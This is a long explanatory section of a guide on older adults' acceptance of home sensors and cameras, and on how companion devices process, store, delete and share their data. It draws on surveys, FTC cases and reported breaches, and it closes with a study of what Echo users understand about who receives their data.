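A room is a crude guide to which sensors people will accept, because they do different things in it. In *Eyes on privacy*, Maidhof, Offermann and Ziefle (2023) surveyed 146 people online, 102 from Germany and 44 from Bulgaria, about how much privacy they needed for 25 everyday activities. The researchers recruited respondents through their own social networks, and about two-thirds had a degree. Respondents were 17 to 81 years old, with an average age of 37, and only nine needed care in daily life. The survey is therefore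 better evidence of how activities compare than of what an 80-year-old would accept.

| Activity | Average need for privacy (1 = very little, 4 = very much) |
|---|---|
| Gardening | 1.43 |
| Washing dishes | 1.82 |
| Meeting friends | 2.25 |
| Taking medicine | 2.28 |
| Chatting | 2.55 |
| Receiving care | 2.85 |
| Showering | 3.55 |
| Using the toilet | 3.70 |
| Sexual activity | 3.90 |

Brushing teeth needed much less privacy than the other bathroom activities. In the kitchen, cooking needed more privacy than eating or washing up. The researchers suggest this is because cooking reveals brand names, unhealthy ingredients and the contents of cupboards.

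The survey then asked people to imagine living with cameras in three situations, each with an accident that the system detected. In the household situation, a fire broke out during chores such as cooking or cleaning. In the social situation, the person forgot to take medicine while spending time with friends or grandchildren. In the intimate situation, the person fell while showering, using the toilet or changing clothes. Respondents rated each situation on a scale from 1 to 6, with a midpoint of 3.5.

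| Average rating (1–6) | Household | Social | Intimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to use the cameras | 4.07 | 3.78 | 3.57 |
| Agreement with the benefits | 4.64 | 4.51 | 4.41 |
| Agreement with the barriers | 3.82 | 4.05 | 4.13 |
| Invasion of privacy | 4.13 | 4.49 | 4.71 |
| Fear of data misuse | 3.94 | 4.27 | 4.49 |
| Sense of surveillance | 4.29 | 4.59 | 4.74 |

Intention to use the cameras was significantly higher for household activities than for social or intimate ones, which did not differ significantly from each other. It fell by half a point between household and intimate activities, but stayed just above the midpoint even for intimate ones. The lower intention for social activities is a problem for an assistant that reads non-verbal cues, because it would film conversations.

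The accidents also differed, so some of the gap may come from how people feel about fires, missed medicine and falls. Because the cameras helped in every situation, the ratings may be higher than they would be for a day when nothing goes wrong.

### Blurred pictures and emergencies

Software can hide some of what a camera records. In *Shapes of You*, Offermann, Wilkowska and colleagues (2023) showed 161 people in Germany real video of someone eating, undressing and falling. The participants were 18 to 86 years old, and 47 on average. They saw each video unaltered and then with each of four filters, which blurred the picture, broke it into large pixels, turned it into a grey relief or replaced the person with an avatar. For each situation, they chose the version they would want a relative, doctor or nurse to see, or chose to have no camera.

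| Choice | Eating | Undressing | Falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camera | 19.5% | 32.1% | 12.4% |
| Avatar | 30.2% | 26.4% | 14.3% |
| Blurred | 18.0% | 11.9% | 12.4% |
| Large pixels | 9.3% | 15.1% | 9.3% |
| Grey relief | 6.8% | 8.2% | 14.9% |
| Unaltered video | 15.7% | 6.3% | 36.6% |

More than a third would let a camera show them unfiltered during a fall, about six times as many as would allow this while undressing. But one person in eight wanted no camera even for a fall, so a family should not assume that someone will accept a camera for emergencies.

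People chose among the filters, but their intention to use the system was below the midpoint of 3.5 with every one, from 3.31 for the avatar to 2.83 for the grey relief. They thought the avatar protected privacy best but was also the easiest to misinterpret, which could matter to a daughter trying to see whether her mother is hurt.

The system in this study filmed all day and applied the filter only when somebody opened the video. Such a filter limits what the daughter sees, but the original recording still exists. People looking at a blurred sample could easily assume that the camera never recorded anything clearer.

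Emergencies can also change which sensor people prefer. Tham and colleagues describe a study in which older adults chose sensors without cameras for their homes, then preferred cameras when the researchers asked them to imagine a dangerous situation such as a fall. But nobody knows when a fall will happen, so a camera has to be running already to capture one, perhaps while the person is undressing. Whether the sensor should be on therefore depends on the person's answer about ordinary days, while their answer about emergencies can decide what the system sends and to whom.

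### Sensors that take no ordinary pictures

People usually object less to sensors that do not show their faces, although the data can still identify them (see the section on posture). In *Attitudes and perspectives of older adults on technologies for assessing frailty*, Bian, Ye and colleagues (2021) presented ten technologies to 15 people aged 65 to 85, in three focus groups in Toronto. Fourteen were uncomfortable with an ordinary camera monitoring them at home all day. All 15 were more positive about a depth camera that showed only a silhouette, and one said she would not mind it in her bedroom.

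A larger US study found the opposite reaction to silhouettes. In *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* (2025), Schoenfeld, Trimboli and colleagues surveyed 112 people in the New York area and held 11 discussion sessions with them. Participants had to be over 50, and nearly all were over 60. Early participants reacted so badly to any image of the body, including those from thermal, depth and radio sensors, that the engineers switched to ultrawideband radio, which produces no picture. Later sessions discussed only that sensor.

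The order in which participants saw the sensors may explain some of this disagreement. The Toronto researchers appear to have shown the depth camera straight after the ordinary one, and a participant called it an improvement on the previous technology. Someone who compares a depth camera with a sensor that produces no picture may be less impressed. Either way, a designer who prefers a depth camera for detecting a lean should not assume that its silhouettes will reassure people.

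Schoenfeld and colleagues also asked where people would accept sensors when healthy and when sick or recovering. The odds of accepting several sensors in a room were higher during illness: 1.75 times as high for the kitchen, 2.65 for the living room, 3.41 for the bathroom and 3.66 for the bedroom. The largest increases were therefore in the bedroom and bathroom, where people were most reluctant when healthy. The paper describes these odds ratios as "times more likely", which overstates the change. For example, if 20% of people accepted several bedroom sensors when healthy, an odds ratio of 3.66 would mean that about 48% accepted them when sick, or 2.4 times as many.

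The participants insisted on being able to turn the monitoring off, partly to protect grandchildren and house guests, even though the sensors they were discussing produce no images.

In Japan, Igarashi and Nihei (2023), in *Survey on the Acceptance of Ambient Sensors*, asked 400 people aged 65 and over, living alone or as a couple, how much they would resist different sensors. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral, the averages were:

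| Sensor | Average resistance |
|---|---|
| Microphone | 4.83 |
| Camera | 4.79 |
| Movement sensor on a wall or ceiling | 4.05 |
| Movement sensor on the floor or under a mat | 3.99 |
| Door or window sensor | 3.56 |
| Carbon dioxide, gas or smoke sensor | 2.87 |

Microphones did as badly as cameras in the Japanese survey. The review by Tham's team, however, found several studies in which people accepted microphones and rejected cameras. The survey described the microphone as a way to detect "biometric information", which may have put people off. A designer should still ask about the microphone separately, since almost every assistant has one. Individual answers varied widely around these averages, and the survey reached only people who use the internet.

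There is much less evidence about bed, chair and floor sensors than about cameras. On average, the Japanese respondents were neutral about floor sensors. The Toronto groups were willing to try a chair and bed mat, and one participant expected to almost forget it was there. Others disliked the idea of having it visible in the living room, asked how they would wash it, or saw no use for it because they were active. One said it would make her feel guilty about how much she sat, and another said she would love one if it heated up and vibrated.

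These reactions may be first impressions of something unfamiliar. In *Perceptions of In-home Monitoring Technology for Activities of Daily Living*, only six of the 33 older adults interviewed knew of any type of environmental sensor. One of them knew about floor mats and chair sensors from working in a home for people with dementia. There is even less evidence on touch, since nobody in these surveys or focus groups was asked how they would feel about a robot pet recording how they stroke it.

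### Does worry about privacy stop people adopting?

Tham and colleagues cite a study that followed people over time and found that the only reason anyone stopped using the technology was that they felt uneasy and panicked under the cameras.

Other studies suggest that privacy matters less. Murad, Munteanu and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy of Voice-Enabled Smart Home Technologies for Older Adults*, interviewed 12 people aged 70 to 90 and showed them devices including an Echo Show, a security camera and a motion sensor. The participants' interest in adopting the devices was not connected to their privacy concerns. Jo, Ma and Cha (2021), in *Elderly Perception on the Internet of Things-Based Integrated Smart-Home System*, studied nine women aged 68 to 87 in South Korea. Eight of them wore a wristband for 24 hours while ceiling receivers tracked their location at home. In focus groups afterwards,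 eight of the nine were happy to share their information with anyone who could help keep them safe.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Tham's team counted how often privacy came up as an objection, while Murad's team looked at whether people with more concerns were less interested. If nearly everyone in a group is worried, worry will not predict who adopts a device and who refuses it. Also, 12 interviews are too few to rule out a link between concern and interest among older people generally.

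Offermann and colleagues come closer to testing the connection. They divided participants into two groups by their acceptance of cameras and their views of the benefits and barriers. Average acceptance was 4.02 in one group and 2.31 in the other. The group that rejected cameras had a greater need for privacy, which was measured separately, and less enthusiasm for technology. The groups did not differ in age, gender, education, health or living situation. So privacy mattered here, although the study measured what people said they intended to do, and its four questions about privacy were not a very consistent measure.

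Some people worry about privacy but decide that the benefit is worth it. Several participants in the reviewed studies said they would accept monitoring if it kept them out of a care home. In the Japanese survey, people rated information security as highly as any other factor when choosing a sensor, but the most attractive reasons for installing one were extra income and lower expenses, ahead of better health. The benefit is less likely to outweigh privacy concerns for an assistant that reads body language, because skipping a wake word is worth much less than staying out of a care home.

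Need for care is the best-supported explanation. It appears throughout the camera review, and the New York and Toronto participants also expected to accept more monitoring if they became ill or frail. However, acceptance depends on whether people feel the need, and they often expect it to come later. In one study in the review, 95.5% of older adults thought cameras would be useful in later life, 25.3% thought they would be useful now, and 15.5% were willing to use them now. Offermann's participants agreed that they would use the camera system only if they depended on care, but on average they slightly disagreed that they would like using it if they were frail.

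Culture is a weaker explanation. Jo and colleagues cite research in which older South Koreans worried less about privacy than younger ones, and in which more educated people were less willing to share information. But they left cameras out of their own trial to protect privacy, so the women never had to consider the sensor that people object to most. The Japanese survey covered cameras and found resistance to them. Of the 50 studies in the camera review, 46 came from Western countries, so it is a poor basis for comparing cultures.

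Limited knowledge of what devices do with data can make people too relaxed or too worried. Murad's participants tended to think that their data, apart from financial information, was "not important to anyone", and they confused smart-home devices with computers and phones. Researchers in the Korean trial had told one woman that the ceiling receivers did not record video, but she still feared that they were monitoring her posture while she changed her clothes. A later section covers how to explain data practices before asking for consent.

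Murad and colleagues also found that other people often bring smart-home technology into an older person's home. If a son buys and sets up a display, his mother's worries may have no effect on whether she gets one, so adoption is a poor measure of what she wants.

Most of these studies asked people to imagine a sensor. Three studies in the camera review followed people over time and found that acceptance grew with familiarity. One participant said the technology had become part of the scenery. Acceptance may have grown because people came to like the technology or because they stopped noticing it. The results may also leave out people who disliked it enough to withdraw early.

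### Asking one person

Averages are a poor guide to one person's wishes, especially since age and health did not distinguish the people who accepted cameras from those who rejected them. The procedure below combines the findings above with some practical judgement, and none of the studies tested it as a whole.

1. Go through the home with her and list what she does in each room, including who visits. The evidence that activities matter is good, though much of it comes from younger people. Making the list with her at home, where she can point to the chair or the medicine shelf, is a matter of judgement.

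2. Show her real output from each sensor, preferably recorded in her own kitchen. Include what the software keeps and what another person would see. A Toronto participant asked for exactly this, a second picture showing what the clinician would see. It is plausible that samples lead to better decisions, but these studies did not compare people who saw them with people who did not. Because the order may affect her answer, show a silhouette both before and after an ordinary picture, and include the option of a button with no new sensor.

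3. Ask about an ordinary day first, then about an emergency. The evidence that the answers differ is strong. Asking in this order is a judgement, meant to stop the thought of a fall from colouring everything else.

4. Ask whether she wants the sensor this month, not whether it would be useful one day. The gap between 95.5% and 15.5% shows how misleading the more general question can be.

5. Start with one sensor in one place, at times she chooses, and make sure she can turn it off herself. Studies consistently find that people want this control. One Toronto participant objected to a camera running all day but would have allowed it for a single hour so that a clinician could watch him or her walk. Starting with only one sensor is a judgement, but it makes it easier to tell what is bothering her.

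6. Ask again after some weeks of use. Attitudes do change with experience, but the evidence does not establish the best interval. Ask about nights as well as days, since *Older Adults’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Passive Sensors to Measure Loneliness* reports that some people barely noticed their sensors while others found the light they gave off at night intrusive. Ask, too, whether she has moved her chair, covered anything or stopped inviting people in.

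It also seems wise to have at least part of the conversation without the relative who wants the system. Participants in two of the reviewed studies feared that their families would use the information to move them into care, and someone with that fear might not mention it in front of the relative.

The answers for a hypothetical woman who lives alone might look like this:

| Place and activity | What may run on an ordinary day | What may happen in an emergency |
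|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, cooking alone | Depth camera on the display, keeping no images | The display sends her daughter a silhouette |
| Kitchen, with a friend | No camera; she wakes the display with a button | She or her friend calls for help |
| Bedroom, changing clothes | Radar, with no picture | The radar system sends an alert without a picture |
| Bathroom | Nothing | She presses a wearable button |

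If a product cannot follow these distinctions, for example because its camera has to stay on when a friend visits, the family should apply her strictest answer for that room or choose another product. They should repeat the questions after a fall, a hospital stay or a change of carer. Since people accept more sensors when they are ill, someone should ask her after she recovers which ones she wants to remove.

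## Deciding where data are processed, what is stored and for how long

Unplugging a sensor stops it from collecting new data but doesn't delete what it has already sent to a company. How much data there is and who can access it depend mostly on where the device analyses its readings and what it keeps afterwards. The designer usually decides both before a family buys the product, so the family's task is to find out which design they are getting.

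### Four designs

The most capable design sends raw data to the company's servers. For example, a kitchen display streams video while a woman is in view, and a large model on the servers infers whether she wants the assistant's attention. The model can distinguish leaning towards the kettle from leaning towards the display, and the company can improve it without replacing any hardware. If the woman falls, her daughter can watch the recording later to see how it happened. But most of the assistant's functions stop working when the internet connection fails.

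Alternatively, the display can analyse the video itself and send the company only derived data, such as the resident's joint positions. The company can still use this data to recognise leans and gestures, or to compare how she walks this month with how she walked in spring. But nobody can use it to read the label on her medicine or, if she is lying on the floor, to find out why.

A third option is for the display to do all the analysis and keep only a list of events, such as "leaned towards display, 10:42". The display can still wake when she leans towards it, alert her daughter to a fall and show how often either has happened. However, nobody can check the list for mistakes afterwards, because a false fall alert and a real one are recorded in the same way.

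Finally, the display can delete everything as soon as it has responded. It can still wake when someone leans toward it, and a robot pet can still respond to a pat, but neither device can adapt to its owner. To detect a lean by a woman with a curved spine, for example, the display has to store her usual posture. Even a product meant to store nothing may therefore need to keep at least one number about her.

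| Design | What the company's staff could obtain | What somebody with the household's password could obtain | What somebody who takes the device could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data sent to the cloud | Live and stored video | Live and stored video | Little, unless the device keeps copies |
| Derived data sent | Joint positions and anything they can infer from them | Whatever the app displays, such as a moving skeleton | Little, unless the device keeps copies |
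| Only events kept, on the device | Any alerts that pass through the company's servers | Alerts, and the event list if the app displays it | The event list |
| Nothing kept | Nothing about the past | Nothing about the past | Settings, and perhaps her usual posture |

An intruder on the company's servers could obtain whatever the staff can access, but from every home at once. If the servers can also send commands to the device, the intruder might be able to switch on a live view, even if the device stores nothing.

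End-to-end encryption changes the first row of the table, because only the household's own devices hold the keys and the company's staff cannot watch the video it stores. Apple's HomeKit Secure Video, which stores video from other makers' cameras, works this way, according to MacRumors' *Apple Planning AI Home Security Camera and Service for 2027* (2026). The company's servers can't analyse the video either, so a device in the home has to do it. If a maker promises only that video is "encrypted", it may still hold the keys.

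Most assistants combine several ways of handling data. A display might delete images of the woman leaning toward it within a second, then stream her next sentence to a server. In the hypothetical kitchen described earlier, half of the 19 daily activations were false, so the display would send nine or ten unintended snippets of audio a day. A family should ask where each sensor's data are processed, what is stored and for how long.

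### How much data one day produces

The table shows how much data each kind of sensing would produce if it ran all day with one person in view and no further compression.

| Data | Assumptions | Amount per day |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 2 megabits a second | 21.6 GB |
| Pressure pad | 100 cells, 2 bytes each, 50 readings a second | 0.86 GB |
| Joint positions | 17 joints, three 4-byte values each, 30 frames a second | 0.53 GB |
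| Event records | 50 records of 100 bytes | 5 kB |

A byte is eight bits, so the video takes up 0.25 megabytes a second. The joints need 17 × 3 × 4 = 204 bytes per frame, or 6,120 bytes a second, and the pad needs 100 × 2 × 50 = 10,000 bytes a second. Multiplying each rate by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives the daily total for continuous recording. A real system would probably record only when somebody was present. If the woman spends four hours a day in the kitchen, a day's video falls to 3.6 GB and the joint positions to about 90 MB.

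These differences affect the company's storage costs and the load on the household's internet connection. Continuous video from one camera would total 648 GB in 30 days. Companies therefore have a financial reason to process data on the device, whatever they think about privacy.

File size is a poor guide to how much data reveal about a person, though. Most of the bytes in a kitchen video encode the wall and the cupboards. A record reading "bathroom floor, 03:12" takes up less than 100 bytes, but an insurer could learn more from it than from an hour of video of her washing up. Six years of event records at 5 kB a day would take up about 11 MB, the same as 44 seconds of the video. Those records could show when she got up on more than 2,000 mornings and how that time changed.

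The pad's file is larger than the file of joint positions, even though the pad senses only how she sits and the joint positions show her whole body moving around the room. Joint positions can also identify a person, as explained in the section on posture. A face vector is smaller still, at about 2 kB if it consists of 512 four-byte numbers, yet matching software could use it to find her in other pictures.

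Small records are also easier to search. Someone who wanted to know which nights a visitor had stayed could find the answer in an event list within seconds, but with video they would have to watch many hours of footage or run software on it.

Keeping less detail has the advantage of limiting how the data can be used later. An event list contains only what the designer chose to detect, but a company that keeps the video can analyse it again in five years for signs of illness that nobody can recognise today.

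### What has gone wrong

The best-documented failures involve security cameras, robot vacuums and voice recordings rather than assistants that read body language. But these assistants use the same kinds of sensor and storage, so they could fail in similar ways. Two of the cases below are known to have involved older people.

**Staff and contractors.** Ring, a home camera company, gave its staff far more access to customers' videos than they needed, according to the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that until September 2017 every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, could watch and download any customer's video. Over three months, one employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women, looking for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". Ring's systems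 did not detect this, and when a colleague noticed and reported it, her supervisor at first told her it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts.

Ring then restricted access in stages, and from February 2019 most staff needed the customer's consent to watch a private video. The FTC alleges that in May 2018, before this change, an employee gave information about a customer's recordings to the customer's ex-husband. Because Ring had not monitored access properly, it could not know how many similar cases there had been.

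Ring (2023) disputed the allegations and said it had dealt with the problems well before the FTC's inquiry. It settled without admitting or denying the allegations and agreed to pay $5.8 million, most of which the FTC later sent to customers in 117,044 refunds.

Contractors may also see images because people have to label examples before software can learn from them. In 2020, workers in Venezuela were labelling pictures taken inside homes by test versions of the Roomba, a robot vacuum made by iRobot. They shared at least 15 of the pictures in social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet and one of a child. MIT Technology Review investigated this in December 2022, then interviewed people who had tested the robots for *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023).

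iRobot replied that the images came from paid testers and employees who had signed consent agreements, and not from customers. The agreements that testers showed the magazine mentioned machine learning, but never explicitly mentioned that other people would look at the images. This matters for companion robots, because many of the older people who live with one are taking part in a trial. They should not assume that a maker's promises to customers also cover them.

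**Keeping data too long.** In another 2023 case, the US government alleged that Amazon kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default. According to the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, Amazon also told Alexa app users in general that they could delete their voice recordings and location data, but allegedly failed to delete everything on some occasions. The FTC said Amazon deleted files from some databases but kept them in others, where it could still use them. Amazon responded that parents could choose how long it kept recordings, or have it keep none.

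**Intruders.** In December 2025, South Korean police said they had arrested four people over the hacking of 120,000 cameras in homes, hospitals, saunas and other places. According to The Star's *120,000 home cameras were hacked for sexual videos, South Korean police say* (2025), the hackers got in easily because the passwords used repeated characters or sequential numbers. Two of them made money from sexual footage, and police could not tell how many people it showed. According to fnnews, one suspect hacked about 70,000 cameras and edited the footage into 648 files for sale.

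Weak or reused passwords also exposed Ring's customers. The FTC's complaint describes how attackers got into about 55,000 US accounts between January 2019 and March 2020. In at least 910 of them, the attackers went further, for example by watching live or stored video, and about 40% of the devices affected were indoor cameras. Some attackers spoke to people through the cameras, including one who sexually propositioned and physically threatened an 87-year-old woman in an assisted living facility. An assistant carries the same risk because it needs a speaker and a microphone to hold a conversation.

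Ring began offering two-factor authentication, which requires a code as well as a password, in May 2019, but fewer than 2% of customers used it that year. A safeguard that people have to find and switch on will protect very few of them, and perhaps even fewer if a son set up the account and his mother has never opened the app.

*One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer his own DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to extract the digital token that proved he owned it. DJI's servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, so a strong password would not have protected the other owners. He could watch through the vacuums' cameras, turn on their microphones and compile floor plans of the homes.

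Azdoufal reported the flaw instead of exploiting it, and DJI told Popular Science that it had fixed it. Because the flaw gave access to live pictures, deleting old recordings would not have protected anyone, but a closed physical shutter on the camera would have.

**Footage without a storage plan.** Nancy Guthrie, 84, disappeared from her home in Arizona on 1 February 2026. She had a Google Nest camera at her front door but no paid storage plan, and Fortune (2026) reports that investigators presumed the footage was lost. Nine days later, the FBI released video of a masked, armed person on her doorstep. The FBI's director said investigators had recovered it from "residual data located in backend systems" (Riddle and Liedtke, 2026, *Law enforcement thought Nancy Guthrie’s smart camera was disconnected*).

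Nest Cam owners without a subscription can see about three hours of event history, according to Google documentation reported in Android Authority's *Nest Cam footage recovered in kidnap case sparks privacy fears* (2026), but the video can evidently survive for longer. A forensics specialist told The Public's Radio (2026) that the camera in the kidnap case had probably uploaded video even without a subscription. Google would have no obligation to keep a non-subscriber's data, but they could remain until something else overwrote them.

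The kind of leftover data that helped the investigators could also exist for any household that declined a storage plan because it didn't want a company to keep its video. Riddle and Liedtke also report that, according to Google's privacy policy, a camera may capture video while it is offline, and the owner may see no indicator light when it sends the footage later.

On-device processing would have prevented only some of these failures. If the recordings had stayed on the devices, Ring's employees could not have watched the bedroom videos and the Venezuelan workers could not have shared the pictures. It would not have prevented the failures involving the hacked accounts and the vacuums, because the owners wanted to see or control their devices from elsewhere. An intruder can try to use any connection that lets a daughter look in from her phone.

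### What current products keep

Of the products described in the opening section, the Echo Show combines several of the four designs, while ElliQ is closest to the first. ElliQ stores data in the cloud, normally for at least six years after the person stops using the robot.

Families who want to check on a parent can also use an ordinary home camera, but these cameras vary widely in what they keep. Google has doubled the free event history on its newest Nest cameras from three hours to six, and provides a 10-second clip of each event. At 2 megabits a second, 50 of these clips would take 125 MB. Google's paid plans keep highlights for 30 to 60 days or offer continuous video history. The longer free history helps a daughter who missed an alert, but it also doubles the period that somebody with her password could look through.

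Apple's HomeKit Secure Video stores recordings in iCloud with end-to-end encryption. MacRumors reports that in iOS 27, Apple's Home app can also write text summaries of motion alerts and pick out highlights for people who pay for at least 2 TB of storage. The summaries do not replace the video.

Households can usually choose whether to use a feature, but have much less say over where their data are processed. An Echo Show user, for example, can decline to enrol her face, but if she asks about the weather, her request still goes to Amazon's servers. A buyer who wants local processing will generally have to look for a product built that way, and should check that it still does its main job with the internet disconnected. A device that passes this test could still store data and upload them later.

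An unreleased Apple camera could bring on-device analysis to many more homes. Tate (2026), in *Apple is reportedly building a smart home camera that won't record video*, describes a device that would use AI to analyse activity without filming it. According to AppleInsider's *Apple's home camera will tell you who's home without showing video footage* (2026), it would describe the household's activity in text, leaving no video for owners or hackers to watch. 9to5Mac, citing the journalist Mark Gurman, adds that the camera would use facial recognition and infrared sensors to identify who is in a room.

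These October 2026 reports describe a product that Apple had not announced, so the details could change. If they are right, the design resembles the third one above, except that it stores sentences instead of short event records. Nobody could watch a recording of the woman undressing, which is a large improvement on an ordinary camera. But a log that names everyone who enters could reveal a relationship she has not told her children about, perhaps more clearly than grainy video would. The family would still need to ask where the text goes, who can read it and how long it is kept.

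### The limits of on-device processing

A promise that images stay on the device may not hold after a software update. Apple's HomeView, a smart display unveiled in autumn 2026, has a camera for video calls and face recognition. Mangalam (2026), in *Apple might be turning its HomeView into a security camera*, reports evidence in the software that the camera could also detect motion, stream live and record video. Chawake (2026), in *HomeView security camera mode spotted in Apple’s software*, traces this to code in version 27.2 and notes that Apple had not announced the feature.

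Apple may never release it, or may leave it off by default. But an update could later turn a display that a family put in the kitchen for video calls into a security camera. Refusing updates is a poor defence, because updates also repair security flaws. Hardware limits are more dependable, because an update cannot open a manual shutter or make a pressure pad take photographs.

Alerts also reveal things that the device never shows in pictures. If a display sends a message each time the woman gets up at night, her daughter learns about her sleep and perhaps her bladder. If it sends one message each morning when she is up, her daughter can tell from a missing message that she stayed in bed. The device would reveal less if it sent an alert only when somebody needs to act, such as when the woman has been on the floor for two minutes.

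Cameras that store little data might still make constant observation seem normal, as Cuadra and colleagues warned in 2022, but this risk is harder to judge. According to 9to5Mac, Apple believes people will place cameras throughout the home so that lights turn off when somebody leaves, or music suits whoever is there. Michelle Dahl, director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, told Riddle and Liedtke that the public has already become too comfortable with cameras at home.

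None of this proves that people's expectations will change, but the total amount of information kept matters as well as the amount each camera keeps. A woman who would have refused one recording camera might accept five that keep only text, and those five could produce a fuller account of her day than the one would have. A family can guard against this by reviewing all the sensors together whenever they add another.

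### Setting a time limit for each kind of data

Keeping recordings longer increases the harm from a single security failure. If a camera records continuously at 2 megabits a second and the system keeps the last three hours, an intruder who gains access once can take 2.7 GB of video. If it keeps 30 days, the intruder can take 648 GB, including footage of every bad night and every visitor in that month.

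A designer can limit storage by asking what each item of data is for and deleting it once it has served that purpose. The possible limits below, for the display that wakes when a woman leans in, are practical judgements rather than research findings.

| Data | Purpose | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| Depth images | Calculating the lean | A fraction of a second |
| Joint positions | Checking that she holds the lean | One or two seconds |
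| Her usual posture | Noticing a change from it | Until a new measurement replaces it or she turns the feature off |
| Daily count of activations | Finding out how many are false | The first few weeks of use |
| Fall alerts | Getting help and discussing what happened | Until she and her carer have dealt with the fall, unless her care records must include it |

Fall detection is the hardest case, because a picture can show whether the fall was real. One compromise is a rolling buffer, in which the device keeps the last 30 seconds of video in memory, constantly overwrites them, and saves them only when it detects a fall. At the same video rate, the buffer would hold 7.5 MB. But a false alarm might save 30 seconds of someone getting undressed, so in a bedroom the buffer should hold silhouettes or nothing.

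The designer should also make deletion automatic. A person who has to remember to delete her recordings every month probably won't, and someone with dementia may not know the recordings exist.

### What deletion deletes

Pressing "delete" removes a recording from the app, but data may remain elsewhere. The storage system may only mark the space as free, leaving the data in place until something else overwrites them. Copies may also exist in backups, in other databases or with a contractor. Transcripts, face vectors and event lists are separate files, so deleting the video may not delete them. A computer scientist told The Public's Radio that deletion can be difficult in practice because engineers did not build the system with it in mind.

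Software trained on a recording can also outlast it. The order settling the FTC's complaint against Ring gave the company 30 days to delete recordings from before March 2018 that staff had reviewed and labelled for research. Ring had 90 days to delete face vectors from the same period and any models or algorithms developed from the labelled recordings. If deleting a model was technically infeasible, Ring's chief executive had to explain why in a sworn statement.

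An ordinary customer cannot demand a sworn statement, but can ask the maker some of the same questions before buying:

- Does deleting a recording also delete its transcript, and any face vector or event record made from it?
- How long do copies remain in backups?
- Has the company used recordings to train software, and can the customer refuse?
- Does closing the account delete everything, or does a separate retention period then begin?

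The last question matters for ElliQ because its six-year minimum storage period starts when the person stops using the robot, so returning the robot does not end the storage. Similarly, resetting a device before giving it away may erase its data but leave the online account untouched, so the household needs to deal with both the device and the account. How long a company may or must keep data also depends on the law, which a later section covers.

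### When the owner dies

It is not clear what should happen to a companion robot's data when its owner dies. *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) reports that Clara Xie, a PhD student at the University of Calgary, is asking older people what they would want. The question is becoming more urgent because some US states now subsidise such robots through public health programmes.

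When a user dies, the storage design determines who has to deal with the data first. If the data are stored on the robot, they pass to whoever clears the house, and that person might sell the robot or give it to a charity shop without realising that it contains a record of the user's daily life. If the data are in the cloud, the recordings stay on a server even after the robot is thrown away. A policy like ElliQ's lets the user end storage early by withdrawing consent, but after the user's death this helps only if the company accepts the request from a relative or executor.

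Her family may also disagree about what to do with the recordings. A son might treasure hearing his mother talk to the robot, while his sister might think listening would be an intrusion, since their mother may have told the robot things because it was not one of her children. The recordings may also include friends and care workers, who have their own reasons to want them deleted.

The simplest solution is for the owner to decide while she can. She could choose someone to close the account, include the robot with her phone and email in her written instructions, and say whether that person should delete everything or save particular recordings first. Deleting everything is the safer default, because a relative who wants a keepsake can ask her for one while she is alive. If the robot belongs to a care provider or public programme, that organisation should agree to wipe it before lending it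 to anyone else.

If she leaves no instructions, the family may need a little time before deleting anything, for example to find out how a fall happened. But they should switch the robot off straight away, or it will keep sensing the people who come to clear the house.

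## Obtaining consent and deciding who may see the data

Even when a display limits what it stores, the person in front of it still needs to agree to its use and to who may see the data. Depending on the design, the manufacturer's staff, an outside developer, a family member and a doctor may each receive some of it. An older person might accept one of these recipients and object to another, but can only do so if they know who the recipients are. The closest study of whether older people know who receives their data is about voice assistants.

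### Five Echo users and 27 cards

In *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026) interviewed the five participants, aged 62 to 85, from the 2023 New York study of ambient interfaces. Each had used an Echo Show for at least five weeks before the interview. A researcher held the interviews by telephone or Zoom because of the Covid-19 pandemic.

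The team turned contextual integrity into a card-sorting task. Two of the theory's five parameters were fixed, because the participant was always both the subject and the sender. Every flow went through Alexa. The cards covered the other three parameters, under the headings "Who Receives", "Data" and "Condition". The researchers filled in some cards from each participant's device log, so someone who had used a stretching app saw the app's maker among the recipients.

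Participants first explained who they thought each recipient was. They then judged whether it would be appropriate for, say, their doctor to receive the times they had used Alexa. Finally, the researcher added conditions, such as the recipient keeping the information confidential or selling it, and participants could change their answers.

| Data | Amazon employee or contractor | Maker of an app they had used | Their doctor |
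|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to a health questionnaire from the doctor | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| Questions they had asked Alexa | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| A list of their interests, inferred from use | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| The times at which they had used Alexa | 2 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 |

Each number is how many people found that flow appropriate, and several of them were unsure or attached conditions. Nobody wanted the doctor to have the list of interests, although four accepted Amazon having it. A setting that simply allowed or blocked "health professionals" would therefore have gone against at least one preference of each of the five people.

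Some of these objections came from people who had said at first that they had none. One 85-year-old told the researcher "I don't care" about others finding out what she said or did. But when she looked at the cards, she objected to her doctor learning when she had filled in the health questionnaire, and said he had no need to know if she was using a dating site. Another participant had nothing to hide, but did not want her questions to Alexa to make her look "crazy". Alexa saves requests to the Amazon account by default, so anyone with the password can read them, including a relative who has it only to get cheaper deliveries.

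None of the five participants thought of "an Amazon employee" as someone who builds or monitors Alexa. Most pictured warehouse or delivery workers, and one was sure that Amazon would know what she bought but could not hear her at home. They also blamed Alexa for Spotify's adverts, since every app plays through the same device. The participant who worried about looking crazy said good morning and good night to her Echo, and trusted it to watch her while she slept. Cuadra and colleagues compare the device to a telephone, which carries a conversation to a friend but isn't the friend. A display that responds when a person leans could easily cause the same confusion, because the person notices only the screen's response.

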